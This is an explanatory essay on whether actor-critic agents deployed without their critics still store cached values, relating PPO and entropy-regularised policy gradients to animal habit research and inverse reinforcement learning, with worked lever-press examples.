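# Where cached value resides in actor-critic agents deployed without their critics

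## What are actors, critics and habits?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. In each round, the agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and ends up in a new situation. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. An actor-critic agent does this with two learned parts. The actor, or policy, maps the agent's observations to probabilities of actions. The critic estimates how much future reward the agent can expect, and the training procedure uses that estimate to correct the actor.

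When training ends, engineers commonly keep the actor and discard the critic, the part that estimates how good a situation is. The actor may still choose its actions very well. Psychologists have long argued about something similar in animals, called a habit, which is behaviour that an animal learned while working for a reward and continues after the reward has lost its worth. Some hold that a habit draws on estimates of future reward that the animal stored, or "cached", during learning. Others hold that it is an action strengthened by repetition and contains no value. The same disagreement applies to a deployed actor, whose internals can be inspected directly.

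### One step of learning

For example, a hungry rat in a box can press a lever to drop a food pellet into a tray, then go to the tray to eat it. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) treats this as a small decision problem with a handful of states. Here s is the present state (tray empty), a is the action (press), r is the immediate reward, and s' is the next state (pellet in the tray). Pressing earns nothing, so r = 0, and the reward comes one action later, when the rat eats. An agent that strengthened each action by its immediate reward alone would never learn to press, which is the problem the critic is meant to solve.

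The critic's quantity is the state value V(s), the reward that the agent can expect from s onwards if it goes on behaving as it does now:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the coming steps, E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum for the case where the agent takes action a in s and follows its usual policy afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

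A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that state. An action can lead to plenty of reward and still have a negative advantage if the alternatives lead to more.

The actor works with a different kind of number. It gives every available action a preference h(s, a), which machine learning engineers call a logit, and the softmax rule turns the preferences into probabilities:

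π(a|s) = exp(h(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(h(s, b))

Each action's probability is the exponential of its preference divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions b. A higher preference means a higher probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

Now let the agent take a step. Suppose the critic's current estimates are V(s) = 0.5 for the empty tray and V(s') = 1 for the tray with a pellet in it, and let γ be 0.9. The agent observes s. The actor gives pressing and its one alternative a preference of 0 each, so each has a probability of one half, and the random draw happens to fall on pressing. The agent receives r = 0 and observes s'. The training procedure then computes the prediction error:

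δ = r + γV(s') − V(s) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4

The first two terms are a fresh estimate of what s was worth, with one step of real experience in it; the last term is the old estimate. The error is positive, so things went better than the critic had predicted, and two corrections follow from the same number. The critic shifts V(s) by a fraction of the error: with a learning rate of 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.54. The actor's preference for pressing also rises in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.5 it goes from 0 to 0.2, which lifts the probability of pressing from 50 to about 55 per cent. A negative error would have pushed both numbers down. (Algorithms differ in the details of the actor's update, and many also lower the preferences of the actions that the agent did not take.)

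Pressing earned no reward on this step, but the actor's preference for it still increased, solely because the critic assigned the next state a high value. This is how the critic's values enter the actor's training. If the critic's estimates are exact, the prediction error, averaged over the action's possible outcomes, equals the action's advantage. At each step, the actor therefore receives a noisy measure of how much better the action is than the actor's average.

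Neuroscientists took up this scheme because parts of the brain seem to work in a similar way. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes how the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain tracks the prediction error. It also describes how researchers have assigned the critic's role to the ventral part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the actor's role to the dorsal part.

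### Why the critic can go

In each step, the agent uses the value estimates only after it has acted. It chooses the action using its observation, the preferences and the softmax rule, none of which includes V. Daw and colleagues note in a footnote to their chapter that the policy alone determines decisions, although a method of this kind has to learn the values of states in order to learn a good policy. Once learning stops, the critic is no longer needed, and keeping it uses memory and computation. A frozen actor is a deployed policy whose weights no longer change and whose critic is absent.

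Many well-known systems were trained this way. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how far a single update can move the action probabilities. It usually corrects the actor with a weighted sum of prediction errors over many steps, rather than the single error used in the example above. OpenAI used PPO to train OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, and a robot hand that turned objects between its fingers. The hand's critic could hardly have been used on the real robot, because during training in simulation it received exact information about the hand and the object that the real robot could not supply. OpenAI also used PPO to train InstructGPT, the 2022 language model that preceded ChatGPT. For InstructGPT, the state was the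 text so far, each action was the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward came from a second model that OpenAI had fitted to people's judgements of answers. The critic was part of the training set-up, and generating text does not require it.

Some newer methods for training language models, such as GRPO, compare several sampled answers with one another instead of using a learned critic, so the resulting policy has no critic to remove. When there is a critic, it often shares most of its layers with the actor, so dropping it removes only a small output layer.

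### How psychologists test for a habit

A rat may press a lever because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual, and an observer cannot tell them apart just by watching the rat. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make the outcome worthless to the animal after training and then see whether it still works for it.

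*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) illustrates the procedure with an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived free, whatever they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the pellet they had worked for, and for others it was the free one. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but it no longer delivered pellets. Rats with an aversion to the pellet they had earned pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free pellet. All the rats had been ill and had developed an aversion to one kind of pellet, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats must have learned which pellet the lever produced.

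Longer training changes the result. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) recounts the classic demonstration, which Adams published in 1982. Adams trained rats to press a lever for a reward, then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Rats that had stopped training soon after mastering the task pressed less in the test, while rats trained far beyond that point kept pressing. Researchers have since treated this persistence as the defining feature of a habit.

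The test has to run without pellets, so it is called an extinction test. If pellets did arrive, the rat would press, taste the pellet and learn that pressing now brings something nasty. Its pressing would then fall even if it had stored nothing about what the lever produced, because a few negative prediction errors in the learning step above would lower its preference for pressing. With no pellets, a difference between groups has to reflect what the rats knew before the test. Withholding food also reduces pressing by itself, so, as Daw and colleagues explain, experimenters compare the rats with a group that goes through the same extinction test without the devaluation.

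Whether a rat forms a habit depends on the schedule of reward as well as the amount of practice. On a ratio schedule, every press has a fixed chance of producing a reward. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster gains the rat little. Perez and Dickinson report a 1983 study in which Dickinson's group matched the chance of reward per press across the two schedules, and devaluation still reduced pressing only in the rats with ratio training. Interval training can therefore produce a habit without long practice. Choice has the opposite effect, as rats that work for two different foods with two different actions remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

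A rat's response to devaluation also depends on its experience with the food. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) devalued the pellets by testing rats when they were no longer hungry. This reduced pressing only in rats that had already eaten the pellets while not hungry, and after long training even that experience made no difference. Dickinson and colleagues attributed the resistance to the many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not to their long exposure to the link between pressing and pellets. When they let overtrained rats eat more of the pellets while not hungry before the test, pressing did fall. A rat's failure to respond to devaluation therefore reflects the rat and its whole history with the food, including but not limited to the number of presses.

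Contingency degradation is a companion test that leaves the value of the food unchanged but breaks the link between the action and the food. The experimenter delivers food when the animal has not pressed, until pressing no longer makes food more likely. In Hammond's 1980 experiment, which Perez and Dickinson describe, the first press in any second earned food with a fixed probability, and free food could arrive at the end of any second without a press. When the two probabilities were equal, the rats did not keep up their pressing. Part of the drop might have come from the extra time they spent eating. Balleine and Dickinson addressed this in 1998 by varying the kind of free food. Their rats pressed less when the free food was the same as the earned food than when it was different. Goal-directed behaviour responds to contingency degradation. A habit responds to neither contingency degradation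 nor devaluation, by the definition that Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) adopt in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*.

### Two accounts of what a habit is

On the cached-value account of Daw and colleagues, a habit is a choice guided by stored values. Caching means giving an action or situation a single number that sums up its long-run future value. In their version of the lever task, the number for pressing is 1, and that number contains no information about pellets. Making the pellets nauseating therefore doesn't change it, and the rat keeps pressing until it has experienced the bad outcome as a consequence of pressing and revised the number. In goal-directed choice, the animal instead uses a model of the task to search forward through what each action leads to. This search takes into account the pellet's current value, so behaviour changes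 at once. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain runs both systems and gives control to whichever has the less uncertain estimate, which tends to be the cache after long training on a simple lever task.

The value-free account draws on an older idea of habit, in which a stimulus can trigger a response without any weighing of outcomes. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) turned this idea into a computational model in *Habits without Values*. In the model, taking an action in a situation directly strengthens the tendency to take it there again, and the habit system encodes no outcomes. They show that this system reproduces the insensitivity to devaluation and to contingency degradation, as well as the effect of the reward schedule on how fast habits form. It also produces perseveration, the tendency of people and animals to repeat their last choice in repeated-choice tasks. In a related chapter,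 Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that if habits grow from repetition irrespective of reward, learning them may not require any form of reinforcement learning.

Under each account, an overtrained rat behaves the same way in the extinction test, so the test can't be used to tell them apart. The accounts differ on the role of reward during training. If a habit is a cached value, unrewarded pressing would have left the rat with a low value for pressing, however often it pressed. But if a habit forms through repetition, pressing would have strengthened the habit even without reward, and reward mattered only because it gave the rat a reason to press.

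A frozen actor falls between these positions. Writers on habit often treat the whole actor-critic as a cached-value system. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, describe an actor that picks the action with the highest expected value, and Daw and colleagues' chapter uses a version whose policy consists of stored advantages. Either agent would still hold cached value after its critic was removed. The actor in a PPO agent instead has preferences, which training does not require to equal amounts of expected reward. It is a reward-trained policy, meaning that reward shaped it but it consults no stored value when it acts. Its preferences did not come from repetition alone, however, because each correction in the example was multiplied by a prediction error computed from the critic's estimates. The values that shaped the actor were stored in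 the critic, which the deployed agent lacks.

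## What does training write into the actor?

A critic's estimates affect the actor only by correcting its weights, so what a frozen actor contains depends on the sum of those corrections. A small task shows most of the arithmetic. An agent chooses once between two levers. The left lever delivers a pellet worth 1, and the right lever delivers sucrose worth 0.5. The trial then ends, so each action's value equals its reward, with Q(left) = 1 and Q(right) = 0.5. The actor is a table with one preference per lever, both starting at 0.

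### The policy gradient theorem

The training procedure has to work out how the expected total reward, J, changes when the actor's weights, θ, change a little. This looks hard, because new weights alter the agent's choices and also the situations it meets later. Sutton and colleagues proved in 2000 that the calculation can leave out the change in those later situations. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the theorem in this form:

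∇J = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Q(s, a) · ∇log π(a|s) ]

The symbol ∇ denotes the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The average E is taken over the states the current policy visits, with less weight on later visits, and over the actions it takes there. Training therefore pushes up the probability of each action the agent takes, in proportion to that action's value.

The agent has no direct access to Q, so it has to estimate it. An actor-critic uses its critic, while the older REINFORCE algorithm uses the rewards the agent collected after the action. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that both are estimates of value, and that replacing them with the immediate reward would generally produce a worse policy. The one exception they discuss is a task with a single choice, like the two levers, where expected reward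 and value are the same number. They warn that such tasks can mislead, so a two-step task appears later.

The theorem has Q in it, but the actor in the previous section learned from a prediction error, which approximates the advantage Q − V. The two give the same average update. To see why, take the form of the theorem that Mei and colleagues use in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), where each state contributes the sum Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s) over all its actions. Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s, a) changes this sum by

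Σ_a V(s) ∇π(a|s) = V(s) · ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = V(s) · ∇1 = 0

V(s) is the same for every action, so it comes out of the sum. The probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so their total has zero gradient. The same argument works for any number that depends only on the state, called a baseline, so V need not be accurate or even be a value. Agarwal and colleagues note in a footnote that the actor's probabilities must still add up to one as its weights change, a condition that the softmax rule guarantees.

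The lever example shows this cancellation. With rewards of 1 for left and 0.5 for right, and even odds of choosing either, V = 0.75. With step size 1, the average update using action values raises the preference for left by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Using the advantages, 0.25 and −0.25, the rise is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. Adding 10 to both rewards also leaves it unchanged, at 2.75 − 2.625 = 0.125. On average, then, the actor learns only from differences between the actions available in the same state. A baseline still reduces the noise in the updates, and leaving it out changes what a single sample does to the actor, which matters for the value-free account.

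Training writes future value into the actor because Q(s, a) includes the discounted value of the next state, as it did when the rat's press led to a full tray. Training does not write in the value of the state where the agent makes the choice.

### Preferences as a running sum

With one preference for each action in each state, the theorem takes a simple form. Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient for the preference h(s, a) is

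1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a)

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in s, again with later visits counting for less. Each step of ordinary gradient learning adds a small multiple of the gradient to the preference for an action. The preference thus becomes a sum of the action's past advantages, each weighted by how often the agent visited the state and took the action at the time.

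Natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, removes those two weights. An ordinary gradient step measures distance by how far the weights move. A natural one measures it by how far the action probabilities move, using a matrix called the Fisher information. For a softmax table, as Agarwal and colleagues prove, the matrix cancels d(s) and π(a|s), and a step of size η becomes

h(s, a) ← h(s, a) + η A(s, a)/(1 − γ)

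After T steps, each preference equals its starting value plus η/(1 − γ) times the sum of the action's advantages over those steps. The update may also add the same term to the preferences of all actions in a state, which doesn't change the probabilities. The sum of advantages doesn't depend on where the agent started its trials, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes.

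Each advantage in the sum is relative to the policy at that step. On the first step at the levers, left has an advantage of 0.25 and right one of −0.25. By the time the agent chooses left 82 per cent of the time, V has risen to about 0.91, and the advantages are 0.09 and −0.41. With η = 1, four natural steps leave left with a preference of 0.66 and right with −1.34. Neither preference is close to the reward for that lever, and the right lever's is negative even though the sucrose it delivers is worth having.

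The gap between the two preferences changes more regularly, because V cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other. Every natural step therefore adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the gap. After four steps the gap is 2, and the agent chooses left 88 per cent of the time. The gap keeps growing. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the best policy in such a task always takes the better action, and that a softmax actor approaches certainty only as its preferences go to infinity. Ordinary gradient steps also widen the gap without limit, but ever more slowly, because the agent samples the worse action less and less. The table gives the number of average updates of step size 1 needed to reach three sizes of gap.

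| Preference gap | Probability of left | Natural gradient steps | Ordinary gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 10 | about 160 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20 | about 22,000 |

The pellet was worth 1 and the sucrose 0.5 throughout, so the gap between the preferences depends on the length of training as well as the difference in value. A gap of 2 could come from four natural steps on a difference of 0.5, or from forty on a difference of 0.05. An observer who knew the preferences but not the training history could tell which lever had the more valuable reward, but not how much more valuable it was.

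A running sum is also slow to reverse, and the longer it has been building up, the longer the reversal takes. Suppose that after ten natural steps the experimenter swaps the rewards, so that left now gives a reward of 0.5 and right gives 1. The gap starts at 5 and falls by 0.5 per step. Four steps after the swap it is still 3, and the agent chooses left 95 per cent of the time, even though every correction since the swap has moved it towards right. It becomes indifferent only after ten steps.

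In a neural network the sum is only approximate, because the same weights serve many states and a correction made in one state shifts the preferences in others. Agarwal and colleagues show that, in this case, a natural gradient step adds the best fit to the current advantages that a small weight change can produce, and how good that fit is depends on the network.

### When training also rewards randomness

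Many training procedures add a reward for keeping the policy random, so that the agent goes on exploring. The usual measure is the entropy of the action probabilities,

H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. An entropy-regularised agent maximises its total reward plus τ times the entropy at every step, where τ, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth. The preferences now settle at finite values.

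At the levers, moving a little probability from right to left raises expected reward by Q(left) − Q(right) per unit moved and lowers the entropy bonus by τ(log π(left) − log π(right)) per unit. At the best policy these effects balance, so the gap in log-probability, which is also the gap in preference, equals the difference in action value divided by τ. With τ = 0.25, the gap is 0.5/0.25 = 2, and the agent chooses left 88 per cent of the time. An agent at this optimum stays there however long training continues.

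The same balance holds in every state of a longer task. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give the result, which for a plain entropy reward is

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ, with V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Q and V here include future entropy rewards, and V also includes the entropy reward for the current choice. At the levers, V is 1.03, which is higher than the reward from either lever because it combines 0.94 in expected reward with 0.09 in entropy reward. Dividing Q − V by τ gives −0.13 for left and −2.13 for right, and the exponentials of these numbers are 0.88 and 0.12.

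Nachum and colleagues reach the same relation in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for tasks in which each action has one fixed result. Written out with the reward and the next state, it becomes

τ log π(a|s) = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The right-hand side is the prediction error from the lever example in the previous section. So in such a task, the log-probabilities of a fully trained actor are the prediction errors that a perfect critic would compute for each action, divided by the temperature. The actor contains these prediction errors but not the V(s) and V(s') used to compute them.

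The entropy term also changes how the preferences treat the past. Schulman and colleagues derive the natural gradient step for this problem, and for the two levers with a step size of 1 it reduces to

new gap = old gap + 0.5 − 0.25 × old gap

Each step removes a quarter of the old gap and then adds the value difference as before, so the gap is a leaky sum in which old advantages fade. Starting from zero, it goes to 0.5, 0.88 and 1.16, and levels off at 2. If the experimenter swaps the rewards after ten steps, the gap changes sign within three, whereas without the leak it took ten steps just to reach zero. An entropy-regularised actor near its optimum therefore retains the current differences in value but not its training history. Anyone who knows τ can recover those differences exactly by multiplying the gap by it, here 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

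Schulman and colleagues treat a more general case, in which the agent is penalised for departing from a reference policy instead of rewarded for randomness. The optimal policy has the same form, except that its log-probabilities are measured relative to those of the reference. The trained actor therefore reflects both value and the reference policy's existing preferences. If the reference policy chose the right-hand lever 88 per cent of the time, its gap of −2 would cancel the gap of 2 that the rewards produce. The trained agent would then pick each lever half the time, and an observer might wrongly conclude that pellets and sucrose were worth the same.

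### Where PPO departs from both

PPO, the algorithm behind many deployed actors, matches neither of these idealised cases. *Actor-Critic Methods*, a set of course notes by Liu, describes its main loop. The agent collects a batch of experience, estimates an advantage for each action it took, and makes several passes over the batch before discarding it. On each pass, PPO computes the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability when the agent collected the batch. If the advantage is positive, the incentive to raise the probability disappears once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability disappears once the ratio falls below 1 − ε.

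This clipping limits how far an advantage can move the actor's preferences in one batch. If the actor starts out equally likely to pull either lever, PPO with ε = 0.2 gains nothing from raising the probability of left above 60 per cent on the first batch, whether left's advantage is 0.25 or 25. Under natural policy gradient, the larger advantage would move the preference a hundred times as far. PPO's preferences still accumulate advantages, and the corrections have the same signs, but large advantages change the preferences less than their size would suggest.

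PPO also does not use the Fisher matrix. On the first pass over a batch it follows the ordinary gradient, so states the agent often visits and actions it often takes have more influence on the update. Its advantages are estimates as well, and Liu explains that a parameter λ sets how much they rely on the critic's predictions rather than on rewards the agent received. Where the critic is wrong, part of its error enters the actor and remains after engineers remove the critic.

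The entropy term differs too. PPO usually has one, which Liu describes as a guard against premature collapse onto a single action. It rewards randomness in the current choice but leaves later entropy out of the returns. Schulman and colleagues call this the naive version because it ignores how an action affects entropy at later steps. This omission makes no difference when there is only one choice to make. In longer tasks, the policy at which the naive updates average to zero is still a softmax, but it uses the current policy's ordinary action values instead of values that include future entropy. When Schulman and colleagues compared the naive version with the full one on Atari games, using A2C, a simpler actor-critic method, the full version did as well or possibly better.

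The strength of the bonus probably matters more than its form. Schulman and colleagues set τ to 0.01 in that comparison, so a value difference of 0.5 would correspond to a preference gap of 50 at the optimum, and the actor would choose the worse action about twice in 10²² trials. In the lever example, ordinary gradient steps took about 22,000 updates to reach a gap of 10, and the time needed grows exponentially with the gap. Where one action is clearly better, an actor trained with such a small bonus will most likely stop far short of the optimum, with a gap that still depends on how long it trained. Where the actions differ in value by only about a hundredth, the actor can reach the optimum, and the gap may be a fair measure of value. A single PPO actor could well contain preferences of both kinds.

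### What the preferences leave out

The preferences follow value most closely in the entropy-regularised agent at its optimum, but even there the policy does not depend on the level of V. Adding 10 to both rewards makes them 11 for left and 10.5 for right. V rises from 1.03 to 11.03, but the difference between the rewards stays at 0.5, so the agent still chooses left 88 per cent of the time.

In principle, the level could survive in the raw preferences, where the softmax rule hides it. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, a 2024 paper, shows that a natural gradient step produces the same policy whether it adds advantages or action values. An actor that added action values would have preferences of 4 and 2 after four steps at the levers, and of 44 and 42 with the extra 10. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the level can be read from the preferences. Ordinary gradient training of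 a table doesn't write the level into the preferences, however. The advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, always add up to zero, so an update raises some preferences by exactly as much as it lowers others. What else a neural network may keep in its inner layers is a separate, empirical question.

Without the level, the actor also loses most comparisons between situations. If one box has the original rewards and another has those rewards raised by 10, the actor has the same two preferences in both, so its preferences don't show that the second box is better. An agent that had learned to choose between two doors leading to the boxes would hold the comparison as a difference of γ × 10/τ between its preferences for the doors, or 36 with γ = 0.9. If training had always placed the agent directly in one box or the other, it would not have learned even this preference. A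 critic compares the boxes directly because it gives each one a number on a common scale.

The identity of the outcome is lost even earlier, before the critic is involved. Reward is a single number, so a pellet worth 1 produces the same corrections as a sip of water worth 1. After training, the actor has a gap of 2 in favour of left, and nothing in that gap refers to pellets. If the pellets later become worthless while the actor is frozen, the gap stays at 2. The critic's values don't identify the outcome either, because they are sums of reward. The next section considers whether the differences the actor keeps should be called cached value.

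### One policy fits any set of values

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turn these losses into a theorem. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Cao and colleagues assume the most favourable conditions: the observer knows the policy exactly, as well as τ, γ and the effects of every action, and the policy is the entropy-regularised optimum for some reward. They then let the observer pick any function V at all, assigning an arbitrary number to each state. The reward

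f(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

makes the observed policy optimal, and the arbitrary V is the true value function for that reward.

The proof is mostly substitution. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Under f, the terms in V(s') cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s). Putting this Q into the formula for the optimal value gives τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/τ) = V(s) + τ log Σ_a π(a|s). The probabilities sum to one, so the last term is zero and the result is V(s). The arbitrary V therefore satisfies the equation for the optimal value. Cao and colleagues show that no other function does when γ is below 1, so V is the optimal value and (Q − V)/τ equals the original log π.

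In the lever example, if the value after the trial is 0, setting the value at the moment of choice to V = 1.03 recovers rewards of 1 and 0.5. Setting V = 11.03 gives 11 and 10.5, and V = 0 gives −0.03 and −0.53. In the last case both rewards are negative, and the agent presses left because that reward is less negative. The policy is the same in all three cases, so it does not determine even the sign of the value.

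With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has n × k numbers, but a policy has only n × (k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The policy therefore leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, and these are exactly the values V(s). Later work on the same problem, including *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), starts from this ambiguity.

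In a task with more than one step, the freedom in V can also move reward from one event to another. In a simplified version of the rat's lever task, with τ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, the rat can press, which puts a pellet in the tray, or wait, which ends the trial. With a pellet in the tray, it can eat or leave. Eating gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. The best policy presses 97 per cent of the time and eats 98 per cent of the time. If we keep this policy and the value of the empty tray but set the value of the full tray to 0, the formula returns a different reward. Pressing now gives 0.90, eating gives almost exactly 0, and leaving a full tray gives about −1. An agent that presses in order to eat therefore has the same policy as one that is rewarded for pressing and punished for leaving food behind. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the action value, which adds immediate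 reward to the value of what comes next, so that the policy reflects only the total.

One way to try to avoid the ambiguity is to treat the log-probabilities themselves as rewards. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect do this, and that it amounts to assuming every state has the same value. This implies that the agent has no interest in what its actions lead to. In the lever task, it would mean that the rat likes pressing the lever for its own sake.

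An observer who knows the policy can work out the values from the reward, or the reward from the values, but can get neither from the policy alone. Cao and colleagues also show that two policies can be enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant, if two agents learned from the same reward with different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the lever task, for example, an agent that learned with γ = 0.5 would press 88 per cent of the time if only eating were rewarded, because it would discount the pellet more heavily. If pressing itself earned a reward of 0.90, the discount factor would make no difference, and the agent would still press 97 per cent of the time.

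A frozen actor can't supply the second policy. The theorem needs a policy that has adapted to the new conditions, which requires further training with the original reward. Moving a frozen actor to a new environment only shows what its fixed preferences do there. Most deployed actors also don't meet the assumptions that Cao and colleagues make. They note that without an entropy term, the observer learns only that the chosen actions were the best available, which is true of any action if the reward is constant. If a PPO actor stopped training early, the observer would also have to know how far its preferences still had to move.

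## Does the actor store cached values?

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer of an entropy-regularised actor can assign any value to each state. That value cancels, however, when the observer compares two actions in the same state. In the rat's two-step task, pressing is worth 0.90 more than waiting whichever V the observer picks. Whether an actor that holds such differences holds cached values depends on how "cached value" is defined.

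### Four conditions for a cached value

As Daw and colleagues describe caching, a number is a cached value if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent has stored it, rather than computing it at the moment of choice.
2. It estimates future reward.
3. It does not identify the outcome that the reward came from.
4. The agent consults it when choosing.

A rat that searches forward through a model of the task computes the value of pressing a lever when it needs it, so that value is not cached. A running count of past presses is stored where the rat could consult it and contains nothing about pellets, but it is not a cached value because it does not estimate reward. A memory that pressing brings a sugar pellet is not one either, because it identifies the outcome. The critic of a PPO agent stores an estimate of reward that does not identify the outcome, but this estimate, V, is not a cached value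 because the agent never uses it to choose.

A frozen actor clearly meets three of the conditions: its weights store the preferences, the softmax rule uses them at every choice, and they do not identify the outcome. Whether a preference estimates future reward is disputed, and the answer depends on how the actor learned.

### Does a preference estimate reward?

A cached value can be wrong and still be an estimate, because learning corrects it towards the reward that follows. In the simulations of Daw and colleagues, the cache gives old experience less weight because the task might change, and its values can level off well short of the true payoffs. If an agent has stored 2 as the value of a lever that yields a reward of 1, the prediction error is −1 and the stored value falls, whereas if it has stored 0, the value rises. Once the value is right, it stays the same on average.

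Preferences do not behave this way under plain policy gradient training, which keeps widening the gap between the two levers' preferences even after it passes the true difference in value of 0.5. With entropy regularisation, the preferences do respond to their own errors. At τ = 0.25, a gap of 5 would fall to 4.25 on the next step, then to 3.69, and eventually settle at 2, which is the true difference divided by τ.

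Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give an example with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. They explain that an actor may settle on always taking the third action or always taking the fourth, since both are optimal, and that its weights could end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. If the actor started with equal preferences, the two best actions received the same corrections on average, and the actor came to prefer one by chance. The gap between their weights therefore can't be an estimate of their difference in value, which is zero.

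An entropy reward keeps the two best actions equally likely. If τ equals the value of one drop, the optimal policy takes the four actions about 5, 15, 40 and 40 per cent of the time, and the log-probability rises by exactly 1 for each extra drop. An observer can therefore recover 0, 1, 2 and 2 from the probabilities, which are the true amounts of juice minus one drop.

By the four conditions, a plain policy gradient actor has no cached values. An entropy-regularised actor at its optimum has cached differences in value, and a PPO actor with a small entropy bonus may have them only in states where the actions are nearly equal in value.

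Differences in value may not be enough for every purpose, however. In the simulations of Daw and colleagues, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its value. With cached values of 1 for left and 0.5 for right, it would choose left 67 per cent of the time, but with 11 and 10.5 it would choose left only 51 per cent of the time. The entropy-regularised actor chooses left 88 per cent of the time in both cases. To choose, the simulated agent needs the level of value, which the actor's preferences don't contain.

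### Why many researchers count the actor as a cache

Gęsiarz and Crockett, who treat the whole actor-critic as a cache, describe the critic as teaching the actor to update an expected value, by adding a fraction of the prediction error to the previous expectation. That is how a critic updates V. The actor's update looks almost the same, as the equations in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* show for a task with a single state:

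V ← V + α(r − V)

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(r − V)

Here α is the learning rate and Qᵢ is the actor's tendency to choose action i, although Q usually stands for an action value. The critic subtracts V from the reward and uses the difference to update V, so its error shrinks as V approaches the reward. The actor uses the same difference to update Qᵢ, so its updates stop when V is accurate, whatever the value of Qᵢ.

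In a very simple task, V and the actor's tendency can be equal. Suppose a rat has only one lever, which always gives a reward of 1, and both numbers start at 0. With equal learning rates, they get the same corrections and both end at 1. With the rates from the first lever example, 0.1 for the critic and 0.5 for the actor, the tendency ends at 5, but V still ends at 1 because its final value depends only on the reward.

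*Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* mixes terms in a similar way. It describes actor-critic algorithms as representing the policy independently of the value function, but defines the actor's variable H as the difference in the actor's "estimated values" for left and right. That label has some justification, because H decays slightly towards zero on every trial and can therefore settle. At the two levers, if H is the input to the softmax rule and the actor's learning rate is ten times its decay rate, a reward difference of 0.5 makes H settle at about 0.99 under the average updates. Doubling the difference to 1 raises H only to about 1.49. H is therefore not proportional to the difference in reward, though someone who knew both rates could calculate that difference from H.

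Entropy regularisation supports the cached-value reading better than this notation does. In the two-step task, neither pressing nor waiting earns an immediate reward, so the difference of 0.90 between them comes entirely from what happens later. About 0.02 of it is the reward for randomness at the second step, and the rest is the discounted reward for eating. The actor stores this difference and uses it to choose, but the stored difference contains no reference to pellets. For such an actor, it is accurate to call the difference a cached value, although it is not the value of pressing itself.

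### Evidence for learning policies without values

Some researchers argue that much of animal and human choice doesn't depend on stored values. In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) review behavioural and neural findings that they think policy gradient models explain more simply than value-based models do. A policy gradient model improves the policy directly, without first learning a value for each action and comparing them. Bennett and colleagues conclude that it is a lightweight alternative to value-based models of how animals and people learn from the consequences of their actions.

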